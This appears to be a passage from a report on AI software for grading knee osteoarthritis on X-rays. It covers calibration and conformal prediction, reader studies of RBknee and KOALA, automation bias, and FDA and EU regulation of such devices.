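Calibration also depends on the mix of patients. Suppose the model is calibrated for the OAI release, where 42.5% of knees are grade 2 or higher, and gives the woman a 53% chance of such a grade. At a site where only 18% of knees are grade 2 or higher, the same image should give about 25%, assuming that knees of each grade look the same in both places. The odds fall from 1.13 to 1.13 × (0.18/0.82) ÷ (0.425/0.575) = 0.33. Developers cause a similar distortion when they show the network extra copies of rare grades during training, which makes its probabilities for severe grades too high. Temperature scaling can't fully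 correct either problem because it applies the same number to every grade, and each grade needs its own correction.

Some recent models report uncertainty separately from the grade. *ClinNet* (2026) describes a network that predicts a severity score and a measure of how much evidence supports it, so that a clinic can pass uncertain knees to an expert. *AGE-Net* treats a prediction as low-confidence if the score is close to a boundary between grades and the uncertainty is high. These measures are useful only if the grades of flagged knees are wrong more often than those of other knees. Developers can check this by setting aside the most uncertain 10% or 20% of knees and measuring how much accuracy rises on the rest.

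### A set of plausible grades

If the program shows only grade 1 for the woman's knee, it will be wrong on 58% of such knees, even with perfect calibration. The doctor also cannot distinguish her knee from one with a 95% chance of grade 1. Her knee has an 82% chance of being grade 1 or 2, and a 92% chance of being grade 1, 2 or 3. If the program shows "grade 1 or 2", the doctor can see that the knee is on the border of osteoarthritis and that the question is whether it has a definite osteophyte.

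These percentages are only as good as the network's calibration. Conformal prediction avoids this dependence by using the network's record on graded films to decide how large the sets must be. For sets that should be right 90% of the time, it works like this:

1. Collect graded films that the network has not trained on. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, used about 500.
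2. Give each film a score for how badly the network's output fits the reader's grade. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability of that grade.
3. Sort the scores and take the 451st smallest of the 500 as the threshold (0.9 × 501, rounded up).
4. For a new knee, include every grade whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.88, the set contains every grade with a probability of at least 0.12, so the woman's set is grades 1 and 2. A less accurate network might have a threshold of 0.91, which would add grade 3 to her set.

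This works because, if the new film is interchangeable with the 500 others, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 501 places in the ranking. The probability that it falls in the lowest 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. So at least 90% of sets will contain the reader's grade, however poor the network is. A poor network produces larger sets, and one that guesses will often list nearly all five grades.

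The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration films and the new films are like random draws from the same pool. *Awake Insights for Obstructive Sleep Apnea* states this assumption for its own use of the method. The assumption fails at a hospital with a different machine, different patients or stricter readers. The hospital can restore the guarantee by calibrating on its own graded films, as long as it doesn't first discard the difficult ones, as the Guangzhou team did with the films its readers disagreed on. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* warns that the calibration set must be fairly large. The guarantee applies to the reader's grade, so a set can contain that grade and still miss the true state of the joint.

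The 90% coverage is also an average over all patients. About 18% of knees in the public OAI release are grade 1. If the prediction sets contained the right grade for 97% of the other knees but only 58% of grade 1 knees, overall coverage would still be 90%. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction* reports a similar problem in grading narrowed spinal canals. Overall coverage was about right, but coverage for the moderate grade was often too low. Setting a separate threshold for each grade worked better. This would be difficult for KL grade 4, because a calibration set of 500 films with the OAI mix would include only about 15 such knees, and for 90% coverage the threshold would have to be the worst score among them.

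With the simplest score, a set can skip a grade, such as listing 1 and 3 but not 2, which makes no sense on an ordered scale. *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging* (2022) introduced a version whose sets never skip a grade. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (Haas, Killmaier and colleagues, 2026) achieves the same with a score that accounts for how far apart the grades are. For each grade, it adds up the squared differences between the network's cumulative probabilities (0.05, 0.47, 0.87 and 0.97 for the woman's knee) and those the network would give if it put all its probability on that grade (0, 0, 1 and 1 for grade 2).

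| Grade | Probability | 1 minus probability | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.92 |

The grade with the lowest score enters the set first. The simple score starts with grade 1. The ranked score starts with grade 2, where the cumulative probability passes one half, and the set grows outwards from there. Haas and colleagues found that their method gave a good balance between small sets and small errors when a set missed the right grade.

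### X-rays that the software should refuse

A network trained only to choose among five grades cannot indicate that none of them applies. Its five probabilities add up to 1 for any image, even an X-ray of an elbow. Conformal prediction does not help, because its guarantee does not cover unsuitable films, which are not interchangeable with the calibration films.

A KL grade is meaningless for a knee with a full replacement, which has no cartilage left to lose. A grade is also suspect if a plaster cast blurs the edges of the bones, or if the film is a side view, which doesn't show the inner and outer halves of the joint separately. Rheumatoid arthritis, an inflammatory disease, can narrow the joint space without producing osteophytes, and a network trained on osteoarthritis might grade the narrowing as if it had the usual cause. The hardest problem to spot is a slightly tilted beam, which can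 make the rims of the shin bone overlap the gap on a film that otherwise looks normal. The network may then report a narrowed joint, and its output won't show that the positioning was at fault.

By contrast, Olsson, Akbarian and colleagues (2021), in *Automating classification of osteoarthritis according to Kellgren-Lawrence in the knee*, kept most of the difficult films. They collected 6,103 knee examinations from a Stockholm hospital, including knees with implants, casts and fractures. They excluded children, repeat examinations of the same person within 90 days, and the 0.6% of cases with very poor images. The network received every view in the examination, and no program located the joint first. Two senior orthopaedic surgeons graded the 300 test examinations and settled their differences by discussion.

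| Grade | Test examinations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 23 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 116 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.87 |

The paper's summary gives a mean AUC of 0.92, but the mean for the five grades is 0.88, so the higher figure must include other categories, such as merged grades. The network performed worst on grade 2. At the published cut-off, it recognised 92% of grade 2 knees but also labelled 39% of the other knees as grade 2, so only about one in six of its grade 2 labels was right.

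Olsson and colleagues concluded that a network can learn to grade knees without anyone cleaning the data first. Their test supports this much better for implants than for casts. Implants appeared in 20% of the test examinations, whereas the casts and fractures were in the training data, and the test set included only weight-bearing films, the standard view for osteoarthritis. But there are no separate results for knees with implants, so good performance on the other 80% of examinations could hide poor performance on those knees.

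All 300 test examinations in the study by Olsson and colleagues have a KL grade, including 39 with a total knee replacement, and the paper doesn't explain what the grade means for an artificial joint. In one example, the surgeons gave grade 0 to a knee with an implant, while the network suggested grade 1 or 2. The heatmap centred on the implant, and Olsson and colleagues suspect that the network was responding to remaining signs of the earlier arthritis. *Who Is the Surgeon Now* (2026), a review of AI in orthopaedics, lists implants among the likely shortcuts, since metal in a joint is evidence of past disease. Training on such films may therefore teach a network to use the metal as a clue, when it would be safer to give no grade.

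Implants are relatively easy to detect. *Application of artificial intelligence in X-ray imaging analysis for knee arthroplasty*, a 2025 review, reports that networks have distinguished knees with implants from natural knees with an AUC of 1. Lee and colleagues trained a single program on 1,439 marked-up images to locate both knees and metal implants before grading. Olsson's network was also trained to identify the view, and a similar check could keep side views from being graded. Evidence on casts, tilted films and other joint diseases is much scarcer, and published KL graders are rarely tested on whether they refuse such films. *ClinNet* reports that its uncertainty measure highlights unfamiliar images, but a hospital would need to know how many of its own unsuitable films the measure catches.

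Any such filter also stops some good films. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 films are unsuitable, and the filter catches 95% of these and wrongly stops 2% of the rest. Staff would have to look at 113 films, 18 of them good, and the network would still grade five unsuitable ones.

A filter cannot catch disease that a suitable film doesn't show. In the Brazilian cohort that Domingues and colleagues used, 9.9% of the people with osteoarthritis on X-ray had it only on the side view. A network that receives only the frontal film could read that film correctly and still give such a knee a confident grade 0.

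## How clinicians' grading changes with AI assistance

The scores in the previous sections are for software working alone. In a clinic, a doctor usually sees the software's grade next to the X-ray and decides what goes into the report. Researchers measure the effect on doctors' grading with reader studies, in which doctors grade the same X-rays with and without the software's output. The researchers then compare both sets of grades with a reference standard.

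The software's accuracy alone doesn't predict how accurately a doctor will grade with its help. Suppose that a doctor working alone grades 75 of 100 knees correctly and the software grades 80 correctly. Both are right on 62 knees, only the software on 18, only the doctor on 13, and neither on 7. If she chose the right grade whenever only one of them was right, she would get 93 knees right. If she always chose the wrong one in those cases, she would get 62, fewer than the 75 she gets alone. If she accepted every software grade, she would get 80.

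### Eleven readers and 225 knees

Mathias Brejnebøl's team ran the most thorough reader study of a KL grader, *Interobserver Agreement and Performance of Concurrent AI Assistance for Radiographic Evaluation* (2024). They collected standing X-rays of 225 people with suspected knee osteoarthritis, 75 from each of three European hospitals. Each hospital recruited four readers from radiology and orthopaedic surgery, some in training and some board-certified specialists, and eleven of the twelve finished. The AI assistance came from RBknee, the commercial product from the earlier Danish test.

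The reference standard was the majority vote of three consultant musculoskeletal radiologists. They gave 52% of the knees grade 0 or 1 and only 8% grade 4, so the sample included many of the mild cases on which readers tend to disagree. The plan was for each reader to grade every film twice, at least four weeks apart. Half of the films would come with the software's output in the first session and the other half in the second, so that practice would not favour either condition.

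The team scored readers with a version of the AUC that uses all five grades instead of a single cut-off. Three of the six junior readers (two radiologists and one orthopaedist) scored clearly higher with AI assistance.

| Junior readers who improved | AUC alone | AUC with RBknee |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Reader B | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Reader C | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The junior reader with the lowest score gained the most from AI assistance. The other three juniors and the senior readers showed no clear improvement. The researchers, quoted in AuntMinnie's radiology news report *AI improves evaluations of knee osteoarthritis on x-rays*, said that assistance produced very strong agreement "while also maintaining grading performance".

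An AUC depends only on how the knees are ranked, so the gains don't show how many more knees the juniors graded correctly at the border between grades 2 and 3, which matters to insurers.

Agreement between readers rose at every level of experience. The team measured it with Light's kappa, the average kappa across all pairs of readers (55 pairs for eleven readers).

| Readers | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All eleven, alone | 0.77 |
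| All eleven, with RBknee | 0.85 |
| Board-certified radiologists, with RBknee | 0.90 |
| The three reference consultants, alone | 0.84 |

Agreement was significantly higher among the board-certified radiologists (0.90) than among the consultants (0.84), but the comparison is uneven. The radiologists had all seen the same software output for each knee, while the consultants graded without the software and shared only their training. A fairer comparison would have given the consultants the software too.

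The readers did not accept every grade the software suggested, because that would have produced a kappa of 1. If the kappa is quadratic and the readers used each grade about as often as the consultants did, the average squared difference between two readers' grades fell from about 0.7 to about 0.5 with AI assistance. That leaves many knees on which at least one reader changed the software's grade.

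*Performance and change impact analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence tool* (Brejnebøl, Boesen and colleagues, 2024), a plan for further analysis of the same X-rays, discloses that Mikael Boesen is a medical adviser to Radiobotics, which makes RBknee, and owns shares in the company. The European Union funded the work through a grant for small companies. The plan also includes a comparison of RBknee 2.1, the version used in the reader study, with the later 2.2. A new version may make errors on different knees, so an update could change the tool's effect on readers.

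### When the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. According to RSNA, about a third of the inaccurate grades readers gave with RBknee's help followed an incorrect suggestion.

That share is compatible with a net benefit. With the software's help, the doctor in the earlier example, who grades 75 of 100 knees correctly alone, might accept 15 of the 18 grades on which only the software is right. She might also accept the software's wrong grade on 6 of the 13 knees that only she would have graded correctly. She would then get 62 + 15 + 7 = 84 knees right. Of her 16 remaining errors, 6, or a little over a third, would come from giving up her own correct grade for a wrong one. Yet those 6 are nearly half of the 13 knees on which the software could mislead her.

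To measure how readily readers accept wrong suggestions, researchers need to count the knees that a reader graded correctly alone but incorrectly with help, and compare that count with the number of knees on which help corrected the reader. The share of errors that match a wrong suggestion doesn't measure this. Even when a reader's wrong grade matches the software's, the software may not have caused the error, because the reader might have made the same mistake alone on a borderline knee.

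The researchers built a web platform that filled in the grading form with RBknee's outputs before the reader began, so readers had to change a field only when they disagreed. In ordinary use, according to AuntMinnie, RBknee supplies an overlay on the image and a written report. Readers who have to enter a grade themselves might follow the software less often, so the rate of automation bias may be higher in the study than in ordinary use.

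Hospitals pre-fill report forms because it saves work. Dargan describes a tool that puts its knee MRI results straight into the radiologist's report template, and general radiologists who used it finished their reports significantly faster. Both the time saved and the risk of automation bias arise because the radiologist no longer writes a finding before seeing the tool's.

Experience only partly protects readers from automation bias, at least in breast imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists of varying experience rated mammograms when they saw a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly.

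| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a test in which the software is nearly always right would not show the difference between them. The inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings. In the RBknee study, the junior readers were the ones who improved, and they may also be the ones wrong grades mislead most often. Reading mammograms is a different task, though, so the drops may not be the same size for knee X-rays.

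Brejnebøl's team excluded patients with acute pain, a previous knee replacement or a positioning device in the picture, as well as repeat examinations and anyone under 20. Some of these films are the ones most likely to get a wrong or meaningless grade, so a hospital that sends all its knee films through the software would probably show its doctors more wrong grades than the study's readers saw. *Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedics*, a 2026 review, points out that other orthopaedic studies do not always measure automation bias directly, so they are of limited help here.

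### Does agreement mean better grading?

Developers and reviewers often present higher agreement between readers as an improvement in grading. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. If two readers give the same knee different grades, at least one of them is wrong.
2. Disagreement therefore reveals errors, and less disagreement means fewer errors.
3. Readers disagree less when they see the software's grade.
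4. So the software makes their grading more accurate.

The first step is sound, except for knees so borderline that no grade is correct. The second is not, because lower disagreement reduces only the minimum number of errors. If two readers disagree on 32 of 100 knees, they have made at least 32 errors between them, or 16 each on average, but they may have made more. Two readers who agree on every knee may have made no errors or a great many.

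If two readers each grade 80 of 100 knees correctly, with independent errors, and both then start copying the same software, they will agree on every knee, including any the software grades wrongly.

| | Each reader correct | Both readers wrong | Readers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 80 | 4 | 64 to 68 |
| Copying software that is right on 80 knees | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Copying software that is right on 70 knees | 70 | 30 | 100 |

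Agreement is perfect in both the second and third rows, but accuracy is unchanged in the second and ten points lower in the third. Copying also makes a second reading useless as a check. When the readers work alone, they disagree on all 32 knees that only one of them grades wrongly, so a third reader can settle those, leaving at most 4 errors undetected. When both copy the software, they agree on 20 or 30 wrong grades, and nobody reviews those grades again.

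Real readers copy the software only some of the time, so whether extra agreement comes with extra accuracy has to be measured against an independent reference. Brejnebøl's study used the grades of consultants who worked without the software. The three juniors who improved became both more consistent and more accurate. Among the senior readers, agreement rose but measured accuracy did not, so their results neither support the fourth step nor show harm. The rise in agreement from 0.77 to 0.85 would be expected if readers had settled many borderline knees by adopting whichever grade the software gave.

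Agreement between readers is useful in a drug trial with many hospitals, because a shared rule for grade 2 keeps the groups comparable even if the rule is slightly off. John Carrino, the radiologist who wrote a commentary on the study, expects more uniform decisions on trial entry and knee replacement. A patient's chance of surgery would then depend less on which doctor read the X-ray. But if the shared software tends to grade a certain kind of worn knee 2 instead of 3, every patient with such a knee could be refused surgery, whereas before, some would have found a doctor who graded it 3.

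### The KOALA studies

KOALA, from the Viennese company ImageBiopsy Lab, measures the joint space and proposes a KL grade and scores for the separate signs. *Artificial intelligence-based computer-aided system for knee osteoarthritis assessment* (Smolle, Goetz and colleagues, 2022) tested it with three board-certified orthopaedic surgeons from one hospital. The surgeons graded 124 OAI knees without KOALA and, at least two weeks later, graded them again in a new order with its report. The researchers excluded nine knees with incomplete grades, leaving 115. They compared how well the surgeons agreed with one another with how well senior trainees had agreed in an earlier KOALA study.

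| Agreement between readers (ICC) | Trainees alone | Trainees with KOALA | Surgeons alone | Surgeons with KOALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL grade | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Osteoarthritis or not | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Joint space narrowing | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Osteophytes | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Sclerosis | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

The surgeons agreed with one another less than the trainees did when grading alone, and about as much when using KOALA. Smolle and colleagues suggest that specialists rely on long experience and pay less attention to the wording of the scale.

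Accuracy rose too, but by less. For telling grade 2 or higher from lower grades, it went from 76% to 82%. Specificity (the share of knees below grade 2 that the surgeons cleared) rose from 65% to 88%, while sensitivity fell from 83% to 78%. The paper's summary reports an increase in sensitivity for osteoarthritis, but the published accuracies fit only a decrease. The three surgeons made 219 readings of knees with osteoarthritis and 126 of knees without, so the changes work out to about 29 fewer false alarms and 11 more missed cases. That is a net gain of 18 correct readings out of 345, or five points, which matches the reported rise in accuracy after rounding.

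Part of that gain may come from the surgeons learning OAI's grading convention. ImageBiopsy Lab trained KOALA on OAI images, and the reference standard here was OAI's consensus grade, so both reflect the habits of the same readers. Working alone, the surgeons gave grade 0 to only 10% of the knees that OAI had graded 0. With KOALA's report, they gave it to 40%. The surgeons may have seen faint changes that OAI's Boston readers ignored, then adopted those readers' threshold. The test excluded OAI patients whose images were used to train KOALA, but this doesn't remove the shared convention.

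Smolle and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that their readers had merely anchored on the software's answer. The readers had trained in reading X-rays, the improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms, and the assisted surgeons did better overall than KOALA alone. The first reason is weak because wrong suggestions strongly swayed even very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. The second is also weak, because readers who rely on cautious software will raise fewer false alarms. The third does show that the surgeons didn't copy every grade, since doing so couldn't beat the software, but they may still have corrected some wrong grades and accepted others.

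The assisted reading also always came second, so any benefit from practice counted in KOALA's favour. ImageBiopsy Lab is among the authors' affiliations, which is another possible source of bias towards KOALA.

A link between assisted grades and patients' symptoms would be better evidence, because symptoms don't depend on how anyone grades. Neubauer, Moser and colleagues (2023) looked for one in 71 X-rays from 46 people in a physiotherapy trial, in *Artificial-Intelligence-Aided Radiographic Diagnostic of Knee Osteoarthritis Leads to a Higher Association*. Two orthopaedic surgeons graded every X-ray twice without KOALA and twice with it, and a radiologist graded each one once without it and once with it. The team then compared the grades with scores from questionnaires on pain and function and from tests of walking and balance.

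With KOALA, agreement between readers rose from 0.68 to 0.86 on Gwet's AC2, another chance-corrected measure. The average correlation between grade and clinical scores moved from −0.158 to −0.207; it is negative because higher grades go with worse function. The grade accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in clinical scores without KOALA and 4.3% with it, calculated by squaring the correlations. With 71 knees, a single correlation has a margin of error of more than 0.2 either way, so a shift of 0.05 is weak evidence of a real change. The shift was clearest for one surgeon and smallest for the radiologist.

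Such a gain could also occur without any better insight into the joint. Random errors weaken the correlation between a grade and anything else, so removing some of them strengthens it. If the agreement figures measure reliability, fewer random errors alone would move the correlation from −0.158 to about −0.158 × √(0.86/0.68) = −0.18. That shift is nearly half the change Neubauer and colleagues found.

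The sample also limits the result. The trial took only people with KL grades 1 to 3 and a body mass index under 33. It excluded people with inflamed osteoarthritis, osteoarthritis after an injury, recent leg surgery, recent steroid treatment or long-term use of anti-inflammatory painkillers. Leaving out healthy and severely worn knees narrows the range of grades, which makes any correlation with the grade harder to detect. The reported mean age of 27.86 is hard to believe for such a group and looks more like a body mass index.

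Neubauer's readers also added up points for the four signs to reach a KL grade. Under their rule, a knee with a definite osteophyte and no other sign gets one point and is grade 1, although the usual criteria would make it grade 2. KOALA was trained on OAI's grades, so its report could contradict the readers' instructions on such a knee. Some of the authors were ImageBiopsy Lab employees, and the company's data manager shuffled the films, presented them to the readers and matched the results to the patients.

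### Time, treatment and patients' health

The reader studies used old X-rays outside the clinic, and no patient's care depended on the answers. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) is the one published account of a first day in real use. It describes how a Copenhagen hospital introduced a knee osteoarthritis algorithm after validating it on outside data and planning the workflow. A local expert judged the software's diagnostic conclusion wrong for the first patient. One error is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it led the team to ask the radiology staff what rate they would accept. The average answer was 6.8% for software and 11.3% for people. Staff who hold software to a stricter standard may check it more closely, or may stop using it after a few mistakes that they would forgive in a colleague.

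Most of the evidence on reading time comes from other kinds of image. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, covers a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. All of the saving came from films that the software marked as normal, which took 2.3 seconds less to read. If the same held for knees, the average saving would be about half a second per film, since only 24% of the films in Brejnebøl's study were grade 0.

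AI assistance has saved more time on tasks that take longer. In *Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies*, four trainee radiologists read 50 knee scans with and without a network's help, four weeks apart. The two in their final year read about 10% faster with it. Specialists already assign KL grades quickly, so faster reading is unlikely to be a hospital's main reason to buy an automated grader.

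No published trial appears to have randomly assigned doctors or patients to care with or without an automated KL grade and then compared treatment or health. The prospective studies of 2025 and 2026 address related questions. *Performance of a Large Language Model for Predicting Clinical and Radiographic Outcomes* (Li and Li, 2026), which had DeepSeek-V4-Flash grade knees from written reports, also had the model forecast the patients' condition six months later. The model predicted the later KL grade exactly for 67% to 68% of patients, depending on the run, compared with 86% for a rheumatologist. On a questionnaire about pain, stiffness and function, its average error was 5.9 to 6.6 points, compared with 3.9 for the rheumatologist and 5.4 for a forecast of no change. Li and Li scored the model and the doctor separately, so their study can't show whether the doctor would have forecast better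 or worse after seeing the model's answer.

*Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) tested AI in a randomised trial, though not on X-rays. Patients at one US clinic who were considering a knee replacement received either educational material alone, or similar material plus an exercise on their preferences and a model's predictions of the operation's benefits and risks for them. The model calculated these from questionnaires and clinical data. The group with predictions scored higher on decision quality (84.4 against 71.4), and more of them received the treatment they preferred (91% against 76%). Rates of surgery and appointment lengths were similar between the groups.

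Their knees also did better at six to nine months, scoring 69.5 against 47.0 on a 100-point scale. It is hard to see how a decision aid could cause so wide a gap when the two groups had similar scores at three months and similar rates of surgery. Patients knew which version they had received, which may have affected their answers. The trial also can't separate the effects of the predictions and the preference exercise, so it gives little idea of what an automated X-ray grade would do.

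A trial of KL graders would have to be large, because most changes of grade leave the treatment as it was. Suppose that 20% of a clinic's patients go on to have a knee replacement and that assisted grading would raise this to 22.5%. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference is:

Patients per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average of the two rates (0.2125) and d is the difference between them (0.025). The result is about 4,300 patients in each group, far more than in any of the reader studies. An outcome that changes more often would require fewer patients. *AI-KOA, PhD Project*, an undated project page, describes a study of one such outcome, which is testing whether a knee osteoarthritis algorithm reduces unnecessary referrals for MRI scans, but the page gives no results.

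## What safe clinical use requires

No published trial has shown whether automated KL grading improves or harms patients' health. A hospital that wants to use it therefore has to work out for itself which errors could hurt a patient and how its staff would notice them.

### How a wrong grade can cause harm

Several US insurers pay for a knee replacement only at grade 3 or 4, so a grade that is too low can keep a patient from getting the operation. Test results for the Korean grading program MediAI-OA, which the FDA (2026) published when it cleared the software for sale in June, give an idea of how often this could happen. The manufacturer, CRESCOM, ran the software on 11,383 OAI knees, and it graded 75.0% of the 1,574 grade 3 knees correctly and about 394 incorrectly. It wrongly gave grade 4 to only about 55 knees in the whole test, so at least 339 of the 394 must have received grade 2 or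 lower. If a clinic copied the software's grades into its insurance claims, more than a fifth of the grade 3 knees would not qualify at that error rate.

The same figures imply that the software graded 2.5% to 3.5% of the knees that were below grade 3 as grade 3 or 4. Such an error could lead an insurer to approve an unnecessary operation. But the surgeon and the patient would still have to choose the operation, whereas an insurer's refusal may prevent one.

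A KL grader can also mislead when its grade is correct. It may rightly give grade 0 to a knee with a hairline fracture or a bone tumour, and a hurried doctor may take "grade 0" to mean "normal". Cropping makes this worse. The 2018 system of Tiulpin and colleagues gives its network only a 130 mm square around the joint, which leaves out a tumour higher up the thigh bone even if the film shows it. Detecting fractures takes a different product. *X-Ray AI Software Gets Expanded FDA Clearance* (Hall, 2026) describes one, AZtrauma, which the FDA first cleared for fractures and later for dislocations and fluid in the joint.

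Software also repeats its errors. Suppose an update makes it assign grade 2 to 2% of all knees when they should be grade 3. If the doctors accept its grades, a hospital that X-rays 10,000 knees a year will issue 200 wrong grades. If ten doctors share the work equally, each will see fewer than two of these errors a month, too few to notice a pattern.

### What the intended use has to specify

Regulators judge a medical device against its statement of intended use, which specifies what the device does, which patients it is for, and who should use it. The US wording for knee graders leaves much unspecified, but a hospital can write a stricter rule.

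| | US indications for MediAI-OA | A stricter hospital rule |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Standing, fixed-flexion X-rays | The same, from machines that the local check covered |
| Patients | No age limits or exclusions | Aged 45 to 79, with suspected osteoarthritis and no implant, cast, recent injury or inflammatory joint disease |
| Who sees the output | Trained professionals, including medical technicians | The reporting doctor, after entering her own grade |
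| Acting alone | Nobody may rely on it alone for a diagnosis | No grade leaves the department until a doctor has read the whole film and signed the report |

The hospital rule uses the same age limits as OAI, which supplied the training and test images. Having the doctor grade first reduces automation bias but also saves less time.

KOALA, RBknee and DeepXray, the other knee graders with US clearance, have almost the same indications as MediAI-OA. Their limit to fixed-flexion films is easy to overlook because the Danish test of RBknee used standing films without fixed flexion, and the later European reader study included straight-leg and whole-leg films. A US clinic that relied on those studies to use the software on straight-leg films would be outside its US indications.

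ImageBiopsy Lab, which makes KOALA, also sells LAMA, a program that measures leg length and alignment. The FDA's document for LAMA shows that more precise wording is possible. It limits the program to people aged 22 or over and rules out films that show ankle replacements or partial knee replacements. The document also describes KOALA's workflow, in which the hospital's image archive sends the film to the software, the software returns a report, and the user accepts or rejects it. DeepXray instead lets the doctor edit individual findings before saving, which is useful when only one is wrong.

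### What the FDA and the EU have accepted as evidence

The FDA cleared all four products through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate, but not that patients benefit. MediAI-OA's predicate is DeepXray. DeepXray's predicates are KOALA and RBknee, and RBknee's is KOALA. KOALA came first, and its predicate was a system for tracking vertebrae, according to the copy of the FDA summary published by the consultancy Innolitics.

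Each manufacturer also submitted a test of the software working alone. The table gives the results for detecting grade 2 or higher, taken from Innolitics' copies of the RBknee and DeepXray summaries.

| Product | Cleared | OAI films in the test | People | Sensitivity | Specificity | Grades reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOALA | November 2019 | 6,597 | 1,149 | 87% | 83% | Below 2, or 2 and above |
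| RBknee | August 2021 | 4,279 | 421 | 88% | 87% | Below 2, or 2 and above |
| DeepXray | September 2023 | 6,114 | 1,121 | 87% | 84% | Below 2, or 2 and above |
| MediAI-OA | June 2026 | 5,691 | 1,173 | 88% | 87% | 0–1, 2, 3, 4 |

Three of the four products are cleared in the US only to report whether a knee has reached grade 2. They do not output the grade that insurers ask for, although RBknee gave readers a full KL grade in the European study. MediAI-OA reports grades 3 and 4, but its indications still describe its purpose as detecting whether osteoarthritis is present.

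All four tests used X-rays from OAI. CRESCOM kept whole clinics out of training, so a patient's two knees could not be split between the training and test data, but the test clinics still shared OAI's X-ray protocol and grading conventions. According to MedTech Dive, Michelle Tarver of the FDA's device centre said in 2026 that developers must train and validate AI on data that reflect the people it is meant for. OAI's volunteers only roughly match the patients a clinic sees.

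The test films are also old. About 96% of those used to test MediAI-OA came from computed radiography, in which a separate scanner reads a reusable plate, and 4% came from newer detectors that produce a digital image directly. Agfa equipment produced 81% of the full set. DeepXray's test set had a similar make-up. A hospital with new direct-digital machines from another manufacturer can learn little from these results about how well the models would grade its own films.

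CRESCOM's 95% interval for sensitivity, 86.6% to 88.5%, is also too narrow. It is as wide as one would expect from 4,785 unrelated knees with osteoarthritis, but the whole test set came from 1,173 people, who contributed almost ten knee images each. Errors tend to be similar across images of the same person, so the true margin is probably between 1 and 3 points either way.

Testing on hospital films is feasible. ImageBiopsy Lab tested LAMA on 189 whole-leg films from clinics in Texas, some showing implants, and two radiologists measured the same films independently. LAMA failed to analyse about 3% of the legs. No comparable failure rate exists for the four knee graders on an ordinary hospital's films. DeepXray's quality check blocked 0.3% of its OAI test films, but research staff had taken those films to a strict protocol.

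In the EU, a device needs a CE mark. The Grand Challenge register of medical AI products lists RBknee as certified in class IIa under the Medical Device Regulation, which requires an outside certifying organisation to review the manufacturer's evidence. The register describes RBknee as a tool to assist healthcare staff, for all knee X-rays with suspected osteoarthritis, a broader group than the US indications allow. RBknee can run automatically once the film is taken and produce a draft radiology report. Unlike the FDA, the EU doesn't publish a test summary for class IIa devices, so a European hospital has to ask the manufacturer for the results.

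### Software updates

Retraining a network changes the device, so under the usual FDA rules the manufacturer must judge whether the change is large enough to need a new 510(k), and document it either way. Since 2022, US law has also let manufacturers seek advance authorisation for a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what such a plan should contain for AI software. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should list the planned changes, describe how the manufacturer will develop, validate and install them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that some modifications still need one. The Congressional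 Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the guidance as nonbinding.

For a KL grader, a plan might cover retraining on images from new X-ray machines, and specify a fixed test set and a minimum sensitivity at each grade. Adding a new output, such as a forecast of surgery, would be a different use and should need a new application.

Knee graders don't seem to use this option yet. The FDA's record for RBknee shows no authorised plan, and neither does the entry for DeepXray in the 510k Database, which copies FDA records. The FDA cleared KOALA before the 2022 law, and its letter for MediAI-OA mentions no plan. Only a minority of AI devices have such plans so far. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, and only twelve of their records mentioned a plan.

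In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance covering the whole life of an AI device, including monitoring after sale. The final version is on the B-list of the agency's publication plans, behind its top priorities.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act imposes additional duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. AI medical devices that need outside certification, such as RBknee, count as high-risk. According to the law firm CMS, the duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Under the Act's original timetable, all its rules would have applied by 2 August 2027.

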